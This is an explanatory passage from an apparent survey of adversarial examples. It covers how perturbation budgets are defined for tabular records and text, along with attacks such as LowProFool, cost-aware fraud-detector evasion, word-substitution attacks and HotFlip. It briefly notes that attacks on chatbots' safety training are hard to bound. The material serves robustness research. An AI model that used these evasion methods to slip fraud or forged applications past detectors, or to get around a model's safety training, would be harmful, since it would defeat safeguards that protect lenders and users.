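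Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested the newer TabPFN-2.5 along with TabICL and XGBoost on two sets of network traffic. They trained a small neural network to imitate each model, attacked the imitation with a form of PGD, and tested the changed rows on the original model. They limited the size of the changes and kept values within the range seen in the data, but any feature could change in any direction, with no checks on types or relations. They accept that the changed rows may not match any real traffic, and describe the results as a weakness of the models in feature space.

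Each attack was also compared with random noise under the same size limit. On N-BaIoT, the share of records for which TabPFN-2.5's answer changed was up to 54.3 percentage points higher under the attack than under noise. On CIC-IDS2017, the attack on TabICL beat noise by 35.1 points at the smallest size limit but by only 0.6 points at the largest. At the largest limit, almost any change to the row altered TabICL's answer, so an attacker gained almost nothing by searching for a particular one.

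## Tabular records: which changes count as small

A distance between two loan applications, such as the 0.5 that Simonetto and colleagues allowed, has no meaning until someone decides how many dollars of income count the same as one year of age. Photographs don't require this decision because every channel value has the same unit.

### One year, one dollar, one account

Suppose a loan applicant is 40 years old, earns $40,000 a year and has six open accounts. If we measure changes in the raw columns, one year, one dollar and one account all count the same. A $60,000 rise in income then counts 20,000 times as much as three new accounts. If the lender had recorded income in thousands of dollars, the same rise would count only 20 times as much.

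The usual remedy is to rescale each column. Min-max scaling subtracts the column's lowest value and divides by its range, so every column runs from 0 to 1. Standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean.

| Column | Range in the data | Standard deviation | A change of 1 after min-max scaling | A change of 1 after standardising |
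|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 98 | 16 | 0.0125 | 0.0625 |
| Yearly income | $0 to $1,000,000 | $40,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000025 |
| Open accounts | 0 to 20 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Suppose the model wrongly approves two changed versions of the application. Version A has $60,000 more income, and version B has three more accounts.

| Distance from the original | Version A | Version B | Nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
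| Raw columns | 60,000 | 3 | B |
| Min-max scaling | 0.06 | 0.15 | A |
| Standardising | 1.5 | 0.6 | B |

A budget of 0.1 after min-max scaling includes A and excludes B, while a budget of 1 after standardising does the opposite. An attack that searches for the nearest adversarial record would return a different record in each case.

The disagreement comes from one very rich applicant, whose income stretches the range so much that ordinary differences look tiny. Without that person, the highest income might be $200,000, in which case version A would be 0.3 away after min-max scaling and B would again be the nearer of the two. So an applicant's neighbourhood can depend on who else is in the table. Standardising is less sensitive to a single extreme value, but it also reflects the other applicants' data rather than how hard a change would be to make.

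### How far apart are two jobs?

Categories have no obvious distance between them. One-hot encoding puts them all equally far apart, because switching from any category to another turns one column off and another on, a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. This is larger than the distance between the lowest and highest incomes in the table, which is 1 after min-max scaling.

The encoding therefore affects which features an attack can change. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, ran four image attacks on one-hot encoded records. On the Adult income data, FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack never changed anyone's race, sex or marital status. This was because they were unable to switch a record from one category to another, not because they contained a rule protecting features that an attacker can't change.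 DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary and sets no fixed limit on its size, changed marital status in 16.8% of the records when it attacked a neural network.

Gower's distance, a measure from 1971, handles both kinds of column. It averages a score over the $m$ features:

$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} |x_i - x'_i| / \text{range}_i & \text{for numbers} \\ 0 \text{ if equal, } 1 \text{ if different} & \text{for categories} \end{cases}$$

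This makes every change of job exactly as large as a move across the whole range of incomes. A better measure would treat some job changes as smaller than others, but it needs a reason for calling two jobs close, such as similar pay or the price of forging the documents an applicant would need.

### Four other ways to measure a change

**Counting changed features.** This measure is the $\ell_0$ count used for images, with a change of category counted as one change. A record has few columns, so each extra change may require the attacker to keep another lie consistent or forge another document. Image attacks suit tables poorly by this measure. On diabetes records with eight features, He and colleagues found that every attack with a reasonable success rate changed more than seven features on average.

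**A separate limit for each feature.** Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) propose uneven budgets of this kind in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*. In the simplest form, the condition is

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Someone who knows the data can then set a separate limit for each feature, allowing, say, two more accounts but only $500 more income. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, object that separate limits ignore the attacker's total cost. If a record has twenty features, an attacker who changes one of them up to its limit and an attacker who changes all twenty are both inside the neighbourhood, though the second may have spent twenty times as much.

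**Weighting by importance.** Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, imagine a bank customer who lies on a loan application that an expert may read. The expert will check the income closely and the number of pets hardly at all, so the customer should lie about the pets. They measure a change $r = x' - x$ by

$$d_v(r) = \|r \odot v\|_p^2,$$

where $v$ holds a weight for each feature and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If income has weight 0.9 and pets 0.1, a change of 0.5 in pets contributes 0.05 before squaring, less than the 0.09 from a change of 0.1 in income. Since nobody had asked an expert for weights, they used the strength of each feature's correlation with the outcome.

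**Largest change and count together.** CaFA, the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, keeps two numbers low: the number of changed features and the largest change relative to a feature's range,

$$\max_i \frac{|x'_i - x_i|}{\text{range}_i}.$$

The largest change alone would permit small edits to every column, and the count alone would let one column run from end to end.

Ballet and colleagues' weighted norm is the only one of these measures that specifies who might notice the change. Their attack, LowProFool, searches for a change that produces the wanted label and has a small weighted norm. On four credit datasets, it fooled a neural network for 86% to 97% of records, compared with almost 100% for DeepFool. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as long as DeepFool's in unweighted Euclidean distance, but smaller in the weighted norm. On the credit-card default data, for example, the weighted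 norm was 0.002 for LowProFool and 0.005 for DeepFool.

LowProFool minimises the same quantity that the test measures, so the result shows that the search works. It does not show that an expert would miss the lie, because no expert looked at the records. Ballet and colleagues also dropped all categorical fields without a natural order, so the customer could not lie about their job.

Comparing the changes with the distances between real records is more informative. On the credit-card data, the average weighted change was 5.9% of the distance from a customer to the most similar other customer. On a set of Australian credit applications, it was about four times the distance from an application to the most similar other one. An altered application in that set typically differed more from the original than the most similar application from another person did.

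He and colleagues found that LowProFool made larger changes to the diabetes data than DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack did. In one record, it raised blood glucose from 86 to 199 and body mass index from 30 to 67. These two features influenced the model most, so a doctor would presumably check them first. The data has only eight features, so there may have been too few unimportant ones to change the model's answer.

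### Would anybody notice?

Much of this work takes over from images the idea that an adversarial change should be imperceptible. He and colleagues break the idea down into seven properties:

| Property | Measure or question |
|---|---|
| Proximity | Distance from the original, $\lVert x'-x \rVert_p$ |
| Sparsity | Number of changed features |
| Deviation | $\sqrt{(x'-x)V^{-1}(x'-x)^T}$, where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the data |
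| Sensitivity | $\sum_i \lvert x'_i - x_i \rvert / \sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$ |
| Immutability | Do features such as race stay as they were? |
| Feasibility | Is every value realistic? |
| Feature interdependency | Do related columns still agree? |

Deviation, also called the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for correlations between features. If income and loan size nearly always rise together, raising income alone counts as a larger change than raising both. Sensitivity gives more weight to features whose values vary little, because even a small shift in them may stand out.

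A record must have the last three properties to be possible, and breaking them can also reveal an attack. In one record from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, DeepFool changed an 80-year-old with no earlier offences into an 18-year-old with 38, but left the age group at "Greater than 45".

A clerk could spot that contradiction without seeing the original record. People who check records usually don't have the original. Participants in a study can compare an altered photograph with the original, but a loan officer sees only one version of an application. A forged income of $100,000 doesn't look any stranger to the officer for being far from the true figure of $40,000. Proximity, sparsity and sensitivity all measure distance from a record the officer never sees, so they are weak evidence of whether the officer would become suspicious.

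*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) used the four numerical properties to compare five attacks on four models and eleven datasets. FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD called BIM limit the largest change to any feature. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for a change that is small in Euclidean distance. To judge whether a change was noticeable, the benchmark used a statistical test that marked a record as an outlier when its deviation passed a threshold.

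| Attack | Outliers, Adult | Outliers, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD and BIM | about 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 20–46% | 22–51% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 14–34% | 6–9% |

On these two datasets, FGSM, PGD and BIM also fooled the models more often, and He and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between success and imperceptibility. Carlini and Wagner's attack often made changes so small that the model's answer stayed correct. But across all the datasets, most of DeepFool's results combined high success with low visibility, so the trade-off is not absolute.

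The settings may also explain part of the trade-off. In the visibility comparison, FGSM, PGD and BIM had a budget of 0.3, so each numerical feature could move by up to 30% of its range. On one dataset, from particle physics, their success had already levelled off at 0.07. The deviation formula, as printed, measures distance from the original record, so an "outlier" is a record that has moved unusually far, not necessarily one that looks unusual.

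### Staying close to real records

If the observer is an anomaly detector, the changed record should resemble the data as a whole. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) attempts this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained on real records. One network turns a record into a code of 8 or 16 numbers, and the other turns a code back into a record. A small change to the code should then produce another realistic record, with its categories and numbers changed together.

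Let $z$ be the code of the original, $\delta$ the change to it, $x'$ the record that the second network produces from $z+\delta$, and $f_i(x')$ the target model's raw score for label $i$. The attack looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda \max\left(f_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} f_i(x'),\ 0\right) + \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

The first term is positive as long as the model still prefers the correct label $y$, and the second keeps the change to the code small. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. To test the result, He and colleagues measured the distance from its code to the centre of the training codes, again using Mahalanobis distance, and called it an outlier if that distance exceeded a 95% threshold. The table gives their results against an ordinary neural network.

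| Dataset | FGSM: success | FGSM: outliers | New attack: success | New attack: outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 94.6% | 100% | 98.0% | 17.8% |
| Adult income | 95.8% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Electricity prices | 59.6% | 0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| German credit | 98.7% | 78.0% | 9.4% | 0% |

On the phishing data the new attack is better in both respects, but on the Adult data it succeeds little more than half as often. It failed on German credit because the autoencoder, with only 1,000 records to learn from, reproduced just 74% of the categories correctly. About a quarter of an applicant's categorical entries would therefore change before the attack began, and these could include entries that the applicant can't alter.

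The test is also rather lenient, because it uses codes from the same autoencoder as the attack. An independent detector might flag more of the records. The study's main score multiplies the success rate by the share of records that are not outliers. This gives the share of attempts that succeed without producing an outlier only if successful and failed attempts are outliers equally often. If half of the attempts succeed and half are outliers, the product is 25%, but the actual share could be anything from 0% to 50%.

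The study also wrongly describes FGSM's budget of 0.5 as 50% of the feature ranges. The study standardises the numerical features, so 0.5 is half a standard deviation. For the invented incomes above, half a standard deviation is $20,000, whereas half the range is $500,000.

### What the change costs

Imperceptibility matters only if a person, or a program other than the classifier, checks the input. Kireev and colleagues consider a fraud detector whose inputs are the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. They see no good way to decide whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible, and they doubt that deciding would help. A criminal who can get $2,000 past the detector has no reason to settle for $201 just because it looks more like $200. In this account, the criminal has to get past only the detector, so the change doesn't have to be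 imperceptible.

They therefore measure a change by what the attacker pays for it:

$$c(x,x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x'_i) \le \epsilon.$$

The price of changing a feature can depend on its type and on the direction of the change, and the prices add up. They also count the gain $g(x)$, what the attacker earns if the record gets through. An attacker who wants a profit of at least $\tau$ uses a changed record only if $g(x) - c(x,x') \ge \tau$. If the edits leave the gain alone, this means

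$$c(x,x') \le g(x) - \tau,$$

so every record has its own budget, and a valuable one has a larger neighbourhood. Dalvi and colleagues' spammers had already weighed costs against gains in much this way in 2004, before images made fixed distances the standard.

For real payment data, Kireev and colleagues put the price of a different device type at $0.10, a different email domain at $0.20 and a different type of payment card at $20. Suppose that the detector blocks a fraudulent payment, and that either of two edits would get it through:

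| | Change device and email | Change card |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed | 2 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance, one-hot | 2 | 1.41 |
| Cost | $0.30 | $20 |
| Profit on a $200 payment | $199.70 | $180 |
| Profit on a $15 payment | $14.70 | −$5 |

The new card is the smaller change by both count and distance, but a sensible attacker would change the device and the email instead. A neighbourhood limited to one changed feature would leave out this better attack. If only the new card worked, an attacker could profit from a $200 payment but not from a $15 one.

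The price of a change need not be proportional to its size either. Suppose an applicant can raise a credit score by paying to share the credit history of someone with a perfect score of 1, and each deal moves the score halfway to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 then takes one deal, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95. Kireev and colleagues assume each deal costs $10,000, so both changes cost the same although the first is five times as large.

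Their attack changes one feature at a time, choosing the edit that gives the largest increase per dollar in the model's score for the class the attacker wants. On the payment data, it succeeded for an average of 45.3% of records across three models with a budget of $10, and 56.6% with $30. At these prices, an attacker with $10 can't afford a new card, so the 45.3% must come from changes costing at most 30 cents. On data about Twitter bots, it succeeded for 80.2% of accounts with a budget of $1,000. It succeeded for only 21.6% when the cost could not exceed the gain, which they set equal to the number of followers, so most of the adversarial examples within the $1,000 budget would have lost the attacker money.

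They also trained models against such attackers. To make this fast enough, they replaced the set of affordable records with a weighted $\ell_1$ ball, onto which PGD can project. Pricing every change in dollars gives the columns a common unit, which makes many of the methods developed for images usable. On home-loan applications, training with the same cost limit for every record did little against profit-seeking attackers, and some settings increased their profit. Training with limits tied to the size of the loan worked better against these attackers, and about as well as the uniform limit against attackers with a fixed budget.

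For the Twitter data, a simpler defence was hard to improve on, because a model that ignored every feature the attacker could change was still 77.3% accurate, compared with 77.5% for the ordinary model. For the home loans data, the same defence reduced accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above guessing.

Kireev and colleagues do not require the changed record to keep its true label. This matters little for a fraudulent payment, which stays fraudulent on any device. But in their loan data, an applicant can raise the income column by a dollar at a cost of one dollar, and real extra income could change whether the applicant repays. A cost limit can replace the norm as a measure of size, but it does not ensure that the true label stays the same.

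The prices are rough guesses, some taken from darknet markets, and they will change. The defender doesn't need exact figures, because a model that is robust at prices set too low is also robust at the true, higher ones. The defender can also put a price on the risk of being noticed. If a clerk would catch one forged $200 payment in ten, the attacker's expected loss is $20 per payment, the same as the price of a new card.

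## Text: what can count as a neighbour of a sentence

An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, the way they could change an applicant's income by a dollar. Nothing lies between "film" and "movie", so the attacker either keeps a word or replaces it. Text therefore has no equivalent of an image's pixel budget of 8/255, and researchers have to specify which other texts count as neighbours.

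### Characters, tokens, words and sentences

A computer stores text as a sequence of characters, but most language models process it as subword tokens, pieces that a program called a tokeniser cuts from the text using a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or misspelt word is several, so a tokeniser might keep "terrible" whole but split "terribel" into "terri" and "bel". A reader hardly notices the two swapped letters, but the model receives different tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and it computes its answer from these vectors.

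An attacker can change single characters, replace whole words or rephrase a sentence, and readers can see all of these changes. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two photographs with different pixels can look identical, but two different texts never do. In one of their examples, changing "film" to "films" in a short review changed a sentiment classifier's answer, yet anyone comparing the two versions can find the added letter. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to the TextAttack software library for text attacks, therefore uses two kinds of similarity, one based on how texts look (as when they differ by a few typos) and one based on what they mean.

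An attacker can invisibly change how a text is stored without changing its wording. For example, adding zero-width characters changes the model's input but leaves the text looking the same on screen. A program can delete these characters before the text reaches the model. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written text, repeats its tests after such a clean-up to separate these tricks from real rewording.

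### Why a ball around word vectors fails

Models turn words into vectors, but almost every point in a norm ball around a word's vector matches no word, so nobody could type the input it represents. A vocabulary of 50,000 words occupies only 50,000 points in a space of perhaps 300 dimensions. A gradient search of the ball, like those used on pixels, will therefore usually end at a point that isn't a word. Moving that point to the nearest real word may not help, because that is often the word the attacker started from.

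The nearest words can also have the wrong meaning. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Opposites do this too, since people write about expensive restaurants and inexpensive restaurants in much the same way. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, list the nearest neighbours of some words before and after applying a correction:

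| Vectors | Neighbours of "east" | Neighbours of "expensive" |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive |
| GloVe after counter-fitting | eastward, eastern, easterly | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |

Their correction, counter-fitting, starts from a set $A$ of word pairs with opposite meanings and a set $S$ of synonym pairs. The distance between two vectors is $d(u,w) = 1 - \cos(u,w)$, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Counter-fitting replaces each old vector $v_i$ with a new vector $v'_i$, chosen to make this sum small:

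$$\sum_{(u,w)\in A} \max(0,\ 1 - d(v'_u, v'_w)) \;+\; \sum_{(u,w)\in S} d(v'_u, v'_w) \;+\; \sum_i \sum_{j \in M(i)} \max(0,\ d(v'_i,v'_j) - d(v_i,v_j))$$

The first term pushes opposites apart until they are at least at right angles. If "expensive" and "inexpensive" start at a distance of 0.2, the pair adds 0.8 to the sum. The second term pulls synonyms together. The third penalizes any increase in the distance between word $i$ and the words in $M(i)$, the set of words that were close to it in the original space. This preserves the information in the original vectors.

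Mrkšić and colleagues took 12,802 pairs of opposites and 31,828 pairs of synonyms from existing dictionaries and databases. Counter-fitting GloVe's vectors with these pairs raised the correlation between their similarities and human judgements from 0.41 to 0.58 on a test of 999 word pairs. In another set of vectors, "bride" and "groom" were still far too similar after counter-fitting, as were "dinner" and "breakfast".

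Counter-fitted vectors became a common source of substitute words for text attacks. The attacker uses them only to list similar words, and the target model can have quite different vectors.

### Three kinds of neighbourhood

**Character edits.** The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *AdaptDel* (2025) defines the neighbourhood as a ball in this distance:

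$$N(x) = \{x' : \mathrm{dist}(x \to x') \le r\}.$$

If each edit affects one character, "film" and "films" are one edit apart. A text of 100 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, has up to 5,327 neighbours at a distance of one. Most contain an obvious typo, but some don't. One substitution changes "The film is now worth seeing" to "The film is not worth seeing", so even a budget of one edit can allow a text with a different true label.

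The limit can also apply to each word separately. *Robust Encodings* (2020) considers an attacker who can add typos to every token of a sentence. If each word may contain one typo, the attacker can make 20 edits in a 20-word sentence and 200 in a 200-word review.

**Word substitution.** Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give each word $x_i$ a candidate set $S(x,i)$, which contains the word itself and its permitted substitutes. The neighbourhood is every combination of choices:

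$$N(x) = \{x' : x'_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i\}.$$

In one of their examples, "best" may become "better", "made" may become "delivered", and "films" may become "movies". They compare this to an $\ell_\infty$ ball, since the attacker may change every word but only to something close. *SAFER* (2020) also limits the number of replaced words to $R$, much like an $\ell_0$ budget.

If paraphrases count as neighbours, the attacker may change word order and sentence structure as well, as long as the meaning stays the same. Nobody can list all the paraphrases of a sentence, but a machine-translation system can generate some of them. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) instead searches a space of codes. It uses neural networks to turn a sentence into a code of 100 numbers, changes the code slightly and turns the result back into a sentence. The code is continuous,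 so small steps are possible again, and most of the resulting sentences are readable. But a small change to the code can change the meaning a lot. Starting from "The man is walking his dog", the method produced both "The man is walking by the dog" and "A man is winning a race".

### Where substitutes come from

Attacks commonly draw their candidate sets from one of four sources, all of which include unsuitable words. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines three of these sources in detail.

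WordNet is a dictionary that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "commend". For another sense, to push for something, it lists "urge" and "advocate". An attack that pools all the senses can therefore produce "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements made in news items by PWWS, an attack that pools senses in this way. In one item, it had changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos". Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% belonged to another sense.

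An attack can find almost any number of neighbours for a word in the counter-fitted vector space. Attacks take from 8 to 50 per word, and the more distant ones are often only loosely related to the original. For "team" in an item about a space race, the 30 nearest words included "squad" but also "appliance", "computers" and "chore".

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to predict hidden words from the rest of the sentence. The attacker hides a word and replaces it with one of the model's top predictions. The result usually reads well, but the new word may not mean the same as the original. In "The food was ___", both "delicious" and "awful" fit. Some attacks leave the original word in the model's input, which helps a little to preserve the meaning.

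Chiang and Lee sorted the 30 best candidates for each word from these last two sources. The averages are:

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Opposite | Other form of the same word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

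A candidate counts as a synonym only if WordNet lists it as one, and nobody checked by hand how many of the others might be acceptable substitutes. But even a generous reader would reject most of the examples that Chiang and Lee print.

The fourth source, HowNet, describes English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) lets one word replace another if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. This gave 11 to 14 substitutes per word on average, compared with about three from WordNet or from counter-fitted vectors with strict limits. For "pie", WordNet had no synonyms, while HowNet gave cheese, popcorn, ham, pizza and dozens more. Zang and colleagues regard many of these as appropriate. Replacing one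 food with another may not matter when the task is to judge whether a film review is positive, but it does change what the sentence means.

Other languages may need different sources of substitute words. *Expanding Scope* (2023) attacks Chinese classifiers with candidates from HowNet and a masked model, and also uses homophones, words that sound the same. Many people type Chinese by pronunciation, so a wrong homophone is a natural mistake, much like a typo in English.

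Most attacks filter their candidates, commonly with a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a whole text into one vector. The cosine between two vectors then serves as a similarity score. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per news item and found that opposites lowered the score about as little as synonyms did. Even with random common words, the average score stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher, while attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Such a filter mostly detects that two texts share many words. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla text, relies on a similarity threshold alone. It acknowledges that the score can be too high for very short texts and that no human has yet checked the results.

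### How many neighbours a sentence has

Suppose a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ substitutes. Every position then has $T+1$ options, including the original word, and one of the combinations is the unchanged text. As Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, calculate, the number of changed texts is

$$(T+1)^W - 1.$$

A 20-word sentence with 8 substitutes for each word has $9^{20} - 1$ neighbours, or about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$. Jia and colleagues report a median of $10^{31}$ possible versions for a film review in the IMDB dataset, and a maximum of $10^{271}$. Even a small image has far more neighbours, but gradients can guide the search through them.

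A limit on the number of replaced words makes the neighbourhood much smaller. If an attacker may replace at most $R$ words, the count is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} \binom{W}{r} T^r.$$

With $W = 20$, $T = 8$ and $R = 2$, there are $160 + 12{,}160 = 12{,}320$ changed texts, few enough to try them all.

The source of the candidates can matter as much as the limit. If 20 words in a text can be replaced, there are about $10^{12}$ changed texts with 3 substitutes per word and about $4 \times 10^{21}$ with 11. Yoo and colleagues point out that a larger search space amounts to a looser definition of a valid adversarial example. They ran the same simple search against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews and changed only the candidates and filters. The search succeeded for 39.5% of reviews with counter-fitted vectors, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet. An attack success rate for text is therefore hard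 to interpret without knowing the candidate sets and filters used.

### Four constraints on a changed text

Morris and colleagues define a successful adversarial example as a changed text that fools the model and meets a set of linguistic constraints. They group these constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with a bad version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

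| Constraint | Changed line | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The meaning is different |
| Grammaticality | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The verb form is wrong |
| Overlap | The same line with "5umm3r's" and a scrambled "compare" | Too many characters differ |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | Shakespeare never wrote "gonna", so a reader may suspect a change |

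Each line in the table breaks mainly one constraint. The version with "winter's" is good English and differs by one word, while the version with "compares" is ungrammatical but clear. A neighbourhood that limits only the number of changed words would include both.

Morris and colleagues, building on the attacker settings of Gilmer and colleagues, note that not every attacker has to meet all four. Someone who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but someone who distributes an illegal copy of a book doesn't have to avoid suspicion, as with the pirated boxing match. What looks suspicious also depends on the setting, since a sentence that is normal in a small child's homework would stand out in an academic paper.

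Attacks often fail to meet the constraints they aim for. TextFooler, a well-known attack that replaces words with their neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space, turned a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike". It also turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical but strange.

### The same meaning for which task?

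The semantics constraint is meant to preserve the true label, because a sentence that keeps its meaning usually keeps its label. Morris and colleagues give an exception in the task of telling Modern English from Early Modern English, where swapping "why" for "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the label. Zang and colleagues mention a classifier that identifies gender from a sentence, where changing "she" to "he" changes the true label. The same swap would not change whether most film reviews are positive or negative.

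A sentence's label can also stay the same when its meaning changes. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the task was to decide whether a sentence about a man walking his dog and one about a man grilling contradict each other. "A man is winning a race" means something different from the dog-walking sentence, but by the dataset's conventions it still contradicts the grilling sentence, so the true label is the same. It therefore meets the definition of a valid neighbour, unlike a perfect synonym in the dating task.

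In sentiment classification, whether a reworded review should keep its label depends largely on how finely the labels divide opinions. One attack that Jia and colleagues describe changed "looked very cheesy" to "seemed supremely dorky". Both are complaints, so a classifier that only separates praise from complaint should give the same answer. A model that predicts a rating from one to five stars may be right to lower its rating, because the new wording is stronger.

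Small changes can also add up. PGD prevents this by projecting every step back into the ball around the original picture, but some text attacks have no such projection. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues, on which Jia and colleagues based their candidate sets, looks up neighbours of the already altered text and may replace the same word several times. Each replacement can be acceptable even though the final word is far from the original. Jia and colleagues call this semantic drift, and avoid it by taking all candidates from the original text and replacing each word at most once.

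Jia and colleagues showed how far such chains can reach when they tried a simple defence that treated neighbouring words as the same word. If A is a neighbour of B and B of C, all three have to go in one group. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours.

A similarity filter can allow the same drift. Chiang and Lee note that one attack, BAE, compares each new version of the sentence with the previous version instead of the original. If such a filter requires a cosine of at least 0.94, which allows an angle of about 20 degrees, five steps in the same direction could turn the vector by about 100 degrees even though each step passes.

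A candidate set is therefore valid only for a particular task. A synonym list that is safe for sorting news by topic may be unsafe for predicting star ratings, and no single list can suit both dating English texts and grading film reviews.

### When there is no single label and no original

The definition of robustness is even looser for chatbots and other open-ended language models, because it requires a correct answer $y$ and only some requests have one. For those that do, such as sums and questions of fact, an evaluator can reword the request and check whether the answer changes, but the rewording has the same problems as before. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making changes that preserve meaning, had a language model judge 313 pairs of original and altered texts. Formatting changes scored 1.00 for preserving meaning and word-level edits scored 0.74. Openings that added a persona or an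 emotional tone scored low, because the judge reasonably treated the result as a different message.

A request for a poem or for advice has many acceptable answers. An evaluator could replace $y$ with the set of these answers, but somebody would have to decide which ones belong in it. As Rando and colleagues observe, developers want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and whether an answer meets such a goal is partly a matter of opinion. Researchers often leave the decision to another language model, which judges less well than people do. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still fail on the inputs that the judge gets wrong.

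Attacks on text often have no original input to stay close to. Researchers limit changes to a picture because the right answer depends on what it shows. A rule that a model must never give harmful help applies to every input, so an attacker trying to get around the model's safety training can write anything. Rando and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to define precisely what an attacker is allowed to do, which is needed to compare attacks and defences.

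## Searching for adversarial word substitutions

An attacker can take a film review with a known label from a test set and search its neighbourhood for a version that the classifier gets wrong. Yoo and colleagues, following Morris and colleagues, divide such an attack into four parts. The goal defines success, such as getting any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The transformation is the kind of edit, such as replacing a word with a near neighbour in a vector space. The constraints are tests that the edited text must pass, such as a grammar check. The search is the procedure for choosing which edited texts to try, and in what order.

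The transformation and the constraints together define the neighbourhood:

$$N(x) = \{T(x) : C_j(x, T(x)) \text{ holds for every } j\}$$

Here $T(x)$ is any text that the permitted edits can produce from $x$, and each $C_j$ is a constraint. Loosening a constraint enlarges the set of allowed texts, while a better search finds more of the errors already in that set. Either can raise an attack's success rate. Many of the attacks published between 2018 and 2020 changed both the constraints and the search, so their success rates alone don't show which had the better search.

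### HotFlip: gradients for whole swaps

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how a white-box attacker can use gradients on text even though no small change to a word exists. They one-hot encode each position in a text, with one entry for every possible character or word. Replacing $a$ with $b$ at position $i$ takes 1 away from one entry and adds 1 to another, so the estimated change in the loss is

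$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

Suppose the gradient at one position is 0.2 for "good", 0.9 for "terrific" and −0.4 for "fine". Changing "good" to "terrific" should raise the loss by about 0.7, and changing it to "fine" should lower it by about 0.6. For a 20-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000, a single gradient computation gives estimates of the change in loss for almost a million swaps.

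FGSM uses the same linear approximation but changes each pixel only slightly, whereas swapping one word for another is a much larger change. The estimate can therefore be quite inaccurate, and HotFlip computes a new gradient after each swap.

Some swaps may fool the model only in combination, so HotFlip uses beam search. A greedy search keeps the best single swap and builds on it, while a beam search of width 10 keeps the ten best texts at every step and extends them all. Suppose swap A raises the loss most, but B and C together would fool the model while A and C would not. A greedy search that has chosen A may never try B and C without it, but a beam search can still add C to the text with B if that text was among the ten best.

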